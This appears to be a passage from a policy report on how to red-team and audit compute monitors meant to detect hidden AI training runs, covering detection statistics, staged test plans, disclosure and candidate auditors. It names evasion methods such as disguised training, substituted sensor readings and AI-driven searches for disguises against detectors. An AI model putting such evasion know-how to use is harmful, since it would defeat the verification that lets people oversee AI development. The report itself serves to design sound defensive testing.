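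Median time to detection can mislead if it covers only the runs that were detected. If a monitor finds four of ten hidden runs within a day and never finds the other six, the median is still less than a day. The share of all runs found within a day, a week and a month is a better measure. The referee should also record how much training the red team had completed when each run was detected, since a run found after it ends has already produced a model.

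The last measure is how much more computing and money evasion takes than openly training an equally good model. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, diluted low-rank adaptation reduced training speed about twice as much for a model with 4 billion weights as for one with 21 billion. Because the burden can vary this much between models, the test should use the kind a real operator would want to train. It should also separate one-off costs from recurring ones. A disguise that takes $5 million to develop adds $5 million to the cost of a single run, but only $500,000 per run if it is used for ten.

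### Why an average is the wrong summary

A detection rate averaged over strategies depends on which strategies the testers included. If Rahman and Tajdari had added 20 more families that the classifier always caught, their mean detection rate would have risen from 92.2% to 96.1%, but an operator using the best disguise would have escaped just as often.

The FIDO Alliance avoids this problem by applying its limit to each kind of fake separately. Its laboratories try 14 kinds on each device, which may accept at most 15% of attempts with any one kind at the lower level of certification and 7% at the higher level. Under the same rule, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would fail at both levels, because it missed more than 15% of cases in three families and more than 7% in five.

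The worst score is also imperfect, because the lowest of 20 uncertain numbers will usually be somewhat lower than the true rate for that family, and some of those families contained only one variant. This is a reason to test the worst strategy again with fresh runs and use the new figure. It doesn't justify going back to the average, except perhaps for a cloud provider whose tenants are mostly unsophisticated and don't know which disguise works best.

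### How many trials are enough?

Engineers call a series of independent tests without a failure a success run, the subject of *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997). A monitor with a true detection rate of *R* catches *n* independent hidden runs in a row with probability *R*^*n*. Setting this equal to 1 − *C* gives the number of runs that supports a claim of at least *R* with confidence *C*:

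*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

Showing 95% detection at 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a miss, and *Quality Digest*, a trade magazine, gives the same figure for factory samples. Showing 99% detection at the same confidence takes 299. Mansfield and Wayman's *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (2002) gives a shortcut called the Rule of 3. After *N* independent trials without an error, the true error rate is probably no more than 3/*N*.

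A rule that allows no misses needs fewer runs but often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true detection rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 runs without a miss. The tester can instead allow one miss in 93 runs, which supports the same claim and gives that monitor a 44% chance of passing. The tester has to choose the rule before the test begins. If a builder could start again after every failure, a monitor with a true rate of exactly 95% would have a 63% chance of passing the 59-run test at least once in 20 attempts.

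False alarms need a different calculation, because they occur over time rather than in trials. If they arrive at random at a rate of *λ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*). This falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3, so showing at 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one a year takes three years of monitored time without a false alarm. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 years. One alarm-free month at one site rules out, at the same confidence, only rates above about three a month.

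Three sites can supply three years of monitored time in one year if their false alarms are unrelated. Testers should also state the confidence level they used. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* warns against the common practice in reliability work of quoting the 50% limit as if it were the best estimate. After three alarm-free years, the 50% limit would be 0.23 false alarms a year, while the 95% limit would be about one.

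These calculations only set a bound on the error rate, and measuring it takes far more data. According to the Rule of 30, a tester must observe at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. NIST (2015), the US standards institute, calculates that this takes 3,000 trials for an error rate of 1%. If a false alarm happens once a year, observing 30 of them would take about 30 years of monitored time.

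### Fifty-nine repeats of one attack

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Mansfield and Wayman explain, using fingerprints, that ten samples from each of 100 people give a tester less information than one sample from each of 1,000. If a fingerprint reader has trouble with one person's dry skin, it will have the same trouble with all ten of that person's samples.

The same is true of disguised training. If a monitor catches an attack because the attack leaves a particular trace, it will also catch the next 58 repeats. Those 59 successes are good evidence that the monitor can detect that attack, but they are little better than one success as evidence that it can detect others.

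Statisticians can estimate how much repeats are worth. If *N* trials come in groups of *m* similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, they are worth about

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. Gargiulo and Kulp's 680 disguised recordings consist of ten repeats for each combination of four strategies and 17 models. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, they would be worth about 124. Even that is generous, because recordings of the same strategy on different models are also related, and nobody can estimate the variation between strategies well from a sample of four.

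The red team should therefore vary the model, the permitted workload around it, the chips and the time of day between runs, and several people should devise attacks independently. The results would then support a claim about each class of attack under varied conditions, but not about all possible attacks. An accurate claim would be worded "at least 95% of runs of the kinds this team could devise", which is one reason to report the team's skill and budget with the result.

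### An example: "this cluster ran only inference this month"

Suppose the cluster has 10,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The parties write the claim as "from 1 to 30 June, the listed chips trained no model" and set the smallest violation at 10^22 operations, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues begins to require monitoring. The adversary owns the site and has the monitor's full design. The red team gets 20 specialists and a year.

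At 40% of peak speed, ten such chips could complete that much training in a month. If a disguise nearly doubled the computing needed, as it did in the simulated facility-meter study, the operator would need about 19. The monitor would have to detect 19 chips out of 10,000, whereas on a 64-chip cluster the same run would occupy nearly a third of the chips. Successful detection on a small cluster can therefore be misleading, so testers have to repeat the test on progressively larger clusters.

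| Step | Site | Red team's task | Pass rule | What a pass supports, if the runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single nodes from two vendors | 93 six-hour runs for each of six classes of disguise, per vendor | At most one miss in each group of 93 | 95% detection for each class, at 95% confidence |
| 2 | Eight connected nodes per vendor | 22 complete runs per vendor, attacking any link | No misses | 90% detection, at 90% confidence |
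| 3 | 1,000 chips with live customers, for three months | Ten complete runs by any method | No misses; no more alarms than the staff can investigate | 74% detection, at 95% confidence |
| 4 | Three production clusters, for a year | Five unannounced runs a month in total | No misses; no false findings | 95% detection and at most one false finding a year, each at 95% confidence |

Step 1 allows a miss because even a very good monitor could easily miss a run somewhere in 12 groups. A monitor that detects 99.9% of hidden runs would have only a 49% chance of completing 12 groups of 59 runs without a miss, but a 95% chance of passing the version that allows a miss. The runs for each vendor would take five weeks on four nodes and use about 27,000 GPU-hours, 230 times as many as Rahman and Tajdari's whole study.

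Complete runs take longer. On 64 chips a disguised run would last about nine days, so 22 of them would take more than six months and 59 would take 17 months. Step 2 is therefore designed to support a weaker statistical claim, and step 3 an even weaker one. Step 3 is meant to expose failures that appear only with many devices, real customers and tired staff, and the evidence about detection rates comes mainly from the other steps.

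Suppose that in step 2 the red team gets one run past the monitor by substituting readings. The monitor fails that step, and the test doesn't proceed to step 3. The builder repairs the data path, and the red team carries out 22 new runs per vendor, including some that attack the repair. The step 1 result still stands, because step 1 tested only the detector, which hasn't changed. If the builder had also adjusted the alarm threshold, step 1 would have to start again.

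The monitor might also fail step 4 because 19 chips are too few to detect. The parties could then raise the smallest violation it must detect to 10^24 operations, which would occupy about a tenth of the cluster for a month even without a disguise, and test that easier claim. This would be legitimate as long as they also changed the published claim.

A monitor that passes all four steps still has to work throughout the month in question. The operator could complete 10^22 operations in about 42 minutes using the whole cluster. If the sensors went offline for an hour on 12 June, the verifier couldn't confirm the claim for June without other evidence about that hour.

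### How much may the red team know?

If a monitor will be used to verify a treaty, the red team should get everything except the secret keys, because a treaty partner would probably have the rest. A cloud provider needs a less demanding test, since a monitor that fails against an expert with the source code may still catch nearly all tenants who break the rules.

Running the test twice, first without inside information and then with it, would settle much of this. The difference between the two results would show how much the monitor depends on secrecy, and so how much a leak would weaken it. Rahman and Tajdari also want further white-box rounds to measure how much performance an informed evader loses. If informed attackers always succeed but have to give up 90% of their computing, the monitor could still be worth having.

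The red team should get the same feedback as a real operator, with the same delay. An operator learns something whenever an inspector asks about an alarm, and learns more from the days when no inspector asks. If the adversary could afford a replica of the monitor, the red team should have one too.

### How can testers publish weaknesses safely?

Publishing every detail immediately could give operators a working way to evade the monitor before anyone has repaired it. A reasonable compromise is to immediately publish the claim, the budget, the number of runs, the classes of attack and every miss, but withhold the technical details until a fixed date. Without a deadline, the builder has little reason to repair the monitor quickly.

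This works less well for hardware, because a software repair might take weeks, but replacing a sensor at hundreds of sites could take a year or more. Until the sensors are replaced, the verifier should stop relying on the affected readings and use other evidence, such as inspections.

Under a treaty, the parties entitled to hear about a weakness include the states that might exploit it, which is a problem ordinary software doesn't have. If the referee tells only one side, the other will suspect that the monitor favours its rival. Telling both sides at once is fairer, but the interim inspections should begin first, so the parties have to agree on them before the test, when nobody knows whose cheating they will prevent.

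### When does an old result stop counting?

Strictly, a test result applies only to the chips and software tested. If every driver update invalidated the result, no monitor would ever have a valid one, but if updates never did, an operator could make the monitor useless through a series of small changes.

The FIDO Alliance has a useful method for this. The manufacturer lists the configurations in which others may build in its device, including details such as the thickness of the glass, and the laboratory tests a range of them. The laboratory also checks that the permitted changes won't interfere with the device. A compute monitor could have a similar list of chips, drivers and network layouts. The test result would still hold after changes within the list. A new chip generation or a retrained detector would require testing again from step 1. A new kind of customer workload would mainly require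 new measurements of false alarms.

Unannounced hidden runs can cover changes that nobody thought to list. Five runs a month make 60 a year, just above the 59 needed for a 95% claim, and each month's runs replace the oldest five. This keeps the evidence current without a full retest, provided that the attacks keep changing.

### What do automated attackers change?

According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, Anthropic decided in early 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Monitors run on similar operating systems, drivers and firmware, so a red team that works without AI tools would underestimate what even a modestly funded opponent could find.

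AI models are most useful for finding attacks. If one in a thousand ways of disguising a training run defeats a monitor, a red team needs about 3,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding one that works, and no team can carry out that many complete training runs. But AI agents can try thousands of disguises against a software copy of the detector, and the team can then test the most promising few dozen on real chips to measure how well they work. The automated search makes it more likely that these are the best attacks. Thousands of attempts by one model may still be variations on a single idea, so the team should use several models and have some people search without AI.

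Defenders gain as well. At the workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification (mathematical proof that software or hardware meets its specification) could eliminate many vulnerabilities. That would help most with the signing of readings and the software that handles them, but it wouldn't stop someone from moving a power probe.

The red team's budget should therefore include the AI models it used and how much it spent on running them. A result may no longer hold six months later, even if the monitor hasn't changed, because an operator can by then rent a stronger model to attack it. Repeating the automated search whenever a much stronger model appears would cost little compared with the rest of the test. If the search finds a new attack, the hardware trials have to follow.

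## Who could carry out the audits, and who would accept their reports?

Most people who use the report of an adversarial test will not have seen the test, so they have to decide whether to believe the testers. Asking five questions will help them more than hearing that the testers were "independent", because a tester can be independent of the builder in one way and dependent on it in another.

1. Who pays? A tester who hopes for more work from the builder has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.
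2. Who picks the tests? A builder tends to pick tests that its system can pass, often without meaning to.
3. Who owns the hardware? The owner can forbid risky attacks or end the test early.
4. Who may block publication? If the builder can, readers will mostly see good results.
5. Who gains from a pass or a failure?

It isn't always obvious who gains from an audit's result. A company that sells monitors gains from a pass, but so does an operator that has secretly found a way around the monitor and wants everyone to trust the device. An operator that finds monitoring a nuisance gains from a failure, as does a rival manufacturer.

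### How independent were the existing tests?

In the published GPU studies, researchers chose the attacks on their own detectors. Amodo Design hosted the GPU for both studies of supply cables and also provided Kimpson with the sensors. The firm could gain customers if people came to believe that power monitoring works. Rahman and Tajdari depended less on such a firm because they tested seven of their nine GPU models on cloud machines and the other two on a laptop and a desktop.

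The funding came from research programmes rather than from companies that sell monitors. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge support from Pivotal Research, where Gargiulo works, and the Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security programme (MATS) supported Kimpson.

Rahman's employer, MIRI, has a political interest in the result, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also work there, looks more practical if monitors work. But MIRI also has a strong reason not to want a flawed monitor to pass, because a state could evade it and build the systems MIRI wants to prevent. MIRI's interests therefore don't clearly favour a pass, though an opponent of the treaty may not find that reassuring.

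None of this is evidence that the results are wrong. Rahman and Tajdari published their 43% detection rate, and Kimpson published the cases in which the monitor failed silently. Someone trying to sell a monitor might have left such results out. Kimpson also released recordings, as did Gargiulo and Kulp, so critics can reanalyse them. Dishonesty is probably less of a problem for self-testing here than researchers failing to think of ways to defeat their own monitors.

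Lucid Computing's planned testbed does better on two of the five questions, because the host institute picks the tests and Lucid can't suppress the results. But Lucid doesn't say who is paying the red team, and it would benefit from a passing result.

Paying testers without compromising their independence is hard in such a small field. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that rules for other auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients paid the same, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within the lower limit and seven for the higher one, and it would struggle to find that many builders of compute monitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, and they want the field to find alternatives to payment by the audited company. One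 alternative would be for a referee to hire the red team with money from a fund that all operators pay into.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that auditing firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people wait before moving between AI companies and auditing firms. A strict waiting period could exclude many of the few people who know how to attack a monitor. They would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead, which seems a sensible compromise as long as the report discloses the arrangement.

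### What does an auditor's report entitle a reader to do?

Auditors can give limited or reasonable assurance about a statement. For limited assurance, they do less work and typically report that they found nothing to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that it is right in all important respects, although they still can't be certain.

For a cluster, a limited-assurance conclusion might be "we found no sign that these chips trained a model in June". A team could honestly sign that after a week of checking records. A reasonable-assurance conclusion would be "in our opinion, these chips trained no model in June". To sign that, the team would need to know how often the monitor misses hidden training, which nobody has measured for a complete system.

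An audit report also has an addressee, usually whoever commissioned it or the company's shareholders. Others can often read it, but the auditor may owe them nothing if it is wrong. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender could sue a company's auditors for fraud but not for mere negligence. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's House of Lords ruled that auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on a company's accounts when buying its shares. The rules differ between countries, but courts have generally been reluctant to make auditors liable to everyone who reads their work.

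If a cloud company commissions a report on its compute-monitoring system and the auditors are careless, a customer or foreign government that reads the report may have no claim against them. The customer could ask in advance for a reliance letter, in which the auditors accept responsibility to a named outsider, normally up to a fixed sum. A regulator could commission the report directly. Liability is of little use to a treaty partner, which needs access to the evidence because no court award would make up for a rival's secret lead in AI.

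Outsiders often won't get that access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Every version should at least state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the whole company. For instance, an operator could offer its best-run data centre for the test and let readers assume the others are similar.

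### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage co-wrote the paper on six layers of verification and works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
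|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Access to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Undisclosed training, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, records of how the company allocates computing, staff interviews | Undisclosed training and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and processes, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year |
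| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, hardware samples to take apart | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

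These levels describe audits of AI companies, not of compute monitors, but the higher levels depend on monitors. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to report that the company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size, which assumes that "monitoring works as intended". A company could therefore receive a high-assurance report based on a monitor that no outsider had red-teamed. Brundage and colleagues include red-teaming of the verification mechanisms only at AAL-4, the level they consider necessary for an agreement between the United States and China. It would be better to require it at AAL-3 too, because the auditor's statement about hidden training can't be more reliable than the monitor it relies on.

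The cost need not be an obstacle. The example test in the previous section used 20 specialists for a year. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $6 million, and the chips would be extra. The total is more than a year of some AAL-3 audits might cost, but all the companies that use the same monitor could share the expense.

### Seven kinds of tester

The table compares the main candidates for testing a compute monitor. The entries are judgements about typical members of each group, and individual organisations will differ.

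| Candidate | Skill | Access to sites and chips | Secrecy clearance | Main conflict of interest | Acceptability abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI institutes | Strong on AI models, weaker on hardware | Good where companies cooperate or the law compels them | Obtainable | Their governments want domestic AI companies to succeed | Good among allies, poor among rivals |
| National laboratories and federally funded research centres | Strong on hardware, tampering and secure computing | Good; many have their own secure sites | Yes | Their sponsors may want to use the monitor for spying | Poor among rivals |
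| University hardware-security groups | Strong at finding new attacks | Poor; few have large clusters | Rare | Grants and equipment from chip companies | Fairly good |
| Commercial security laboratories | Strong on chips and physical attacks | Good under contract | Some | The client pays | Depends on the home country |
| Non-profit evaluators | Strong on AI models, weaker on hardware | Usually by invitation | Few | Donors and staff may have strong views on AI | Mixed |
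| An international agency | It would have to hire or borrow experts | Whatever the treaty grants | It would need its own rules | Pressure from member states | Best for countries outside the main rivalry |
| Joint teams from rival states | Limited by the weaker side | Whatever both states allow | Very difficult | Each side may hide what it finds | Good between the two states |

The American government institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. CAISI would lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would build prototypes, set up hardware testbeds, coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and hold prize competitions. This would help with the shortage of places where red teams can attack a monitor. However,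 CAISI would have helped build the systems, so someone else should referee their final tests.

CAISI may not yet have the capacity for either job. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging CAISI, at an estimated cost of $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, including computers in high-security facilities. The proposal is mainly about evaluating dangerous AI models, but a red team testing a monitoring system could use the same kind of facility. Britain's AI Security Institute has some relevant experience. According to Brundage and colleagues, it took part in a trial with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined that used protected areas of H100 chips to let both sides keep their secrets during an evaluation. The trial used only small systems that weren't in production.

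Federally funded research and development centres are American non-profits that work mainly for a government sponsor. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes that four of them, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) now helps set the classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models meet them. Under the proposal, a research centre would run the tests and report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it or is "undetermined", but the NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

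Much of the proposal's reasoning applies to compute monitors, although it doesn't cover them. The centres have secure buildings, staff with security clearances, and income that AI companies don't control. The "undetermined" verdict would also be useful, because a referee with too few trials shouldn't have to choose between a pass and a failure. The same organisation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this type under the Commerce Department.

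The Energy Department's national laboratories could also host tests. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes large GPU systems that can hold sensitive data and that the laboratories already use to red-team AI models. Such laboratories can also be good at attacking physical equipment, as teams at Los Alamos and Argonne showed by defeating many seals.

A research centre that is independent of companies may still depend on the government, though. If it found that a monitor leaked an operator's secrets, its government sponsor might prefer to keep quiet and exploit the leak. Operators would have reason to worry about this, especially foreign ones.

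University groups have more freedom to publish, and university researchers exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions and the flaw in Infineon's chips after official checks had missed them. Their main difficulty is access. Brundage and colleagues point out that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, which is a problem for groups that recruit internationally. They also recommend legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. Without it, a group that breaks a manufacturer's firmware may need legal advice before disclosing what it found.

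Commercial laboratories have the equipment to open chips and sensors, and testing is their business. The Infineon case shows the risk of letting the manufacturer hire them to test against a fixed list of requirements. The laboratories would probably be more useful if the referee hired them and told them to find any weakness they could.

A good test would combine several of these groups. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. For a compute monitor, a university group could devise new ways to disguise training while a commercial laboratory tampered with the sensors, both working at a national laboratory. This arrangement would probably satisfy a domestic regulator, which can inspect the testers' records and punish them for misconduct.

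### Why a treaty partner might still say no

A foreign government has no such power over the testers. If an American laboratory approves a monitor for American data centres, China has to consider that the laboratory may have found a way to evade the monitor and told only Washington. China also has to consider that the same monitor, if the laboratory approves it for Chinese data centres, may be designed for spying. Using more skilled testers doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because they are more likely to have found something worth hiding. The United States would have the same concerns about a Chinese laboratory.

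One option is parallel testing, in which each state's own red team attacks the same design separately. Suppose a monitor has a serious flaw and each team independently has a 60% chance of finding it. If both teams report honestly, the flaw will go unreported only 16% of the time. But a state that doesn't trust the other team at all has to rely on its own, which will miss the flaw 40% of the time. According to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, China has essentially no research community working on treaty verification, so it would have to train some experts before this approach could satisfy it. The United States would also have an interest in that training if it wanted China to accept the result.

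With a joint team, both sides see the same evidence, which makes it easier to agree on what happened. But each side has to show the other how it attacks hardware, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to allow that. Joint and separate audits could be combined. Each side's team would search for attacks in private, then demonstrate any that succeeded in front of the other side and a referee. Only a demonstrated attack would count as a failure of the monitor, so neither state could block a monitor just by claiming to have broken it.

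This still wouldn't force a team to reveal everything. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state operates its own chips as well as checking the other's, so a team that finds a way to hide training may want to keep it secret for its own state to use later. The main deterrent is that the other side may find the same weakness and use it first. Each state has a clear motive to report leaks in monitors that will sit in its own data centres, so a team's reports on leaks should be easier to trust than its reports on ways to hide training.

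The system's design can also reduce how much the two sides have to agree on. Cankaya proposes separating the powerful computers that re-run work from small, simple devices that hash data, compare results and control what information leaves the room. Security would depend mainly on these devices, and each side would trust its own. A red team can examine a small device much more thoroughly than a GPU. Harack and colleagues see a need for a shared data centre that both states have verified and that can process sensitive evidence without revealing it. The states could use the same approach to prepare a neutral site for the tests.

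*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several independently selected audit teams at AAL-4, with "no shared dependencies", and notes that their members may need to come from several countries and hold security clearances. Two national teams would not meet that standard if both rented their GPUs from Amodo or both used Nvidia's software to read the sensors.

Other countries would have their own doubts, because a monitor that satisfied both the United States and China might still leak the secrets of a French or Indian operator, and neither superpower would have much reason to look for such leaks. An international agency could represent those countries as an observer or a referee. But no such agency exists for AI, and Krawec rates the feasibility of even a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as low without one. An agency could begin by supervising national teams' tests, which would require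 far fewer experts than running the tests itself.

### What have governments and companies promised?

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadlines and doesn't specify who decides when a test is appropriate. The United States and China didn't sign it.

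In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would include independent checks and the disclosure of risks. So far this is only a plan to negotiate. The compact could reach the United States and China, which are both G20 members and are the two countries whose agreement matters most for monitoring chips.

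In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks companies to give the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Access is voluntary and is meant for a cybersecurity review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would add independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

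The industry's position leaves developers much discretion over outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading AI developers, says that developers "may" engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. It distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer did its own tests, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Both would be useful for a compute monitor, but only robustness assessments can uncover an attack that the builder never considered. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and called for independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies.

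None of these commitments appears to require anyone to test a compute-monitoring system. They cover AI models, the companies that build them and the incidents they cause. The Chip Security Act comes closer, but it concerns where chips are rather than what they are doing. The Institute for Progress has proposed two steps that would fill part of the gap. The United States would use its existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes would work together to develop the technical capacity for verification. Neither step would need a finished treaty, and both could start with an exchange of test plans.
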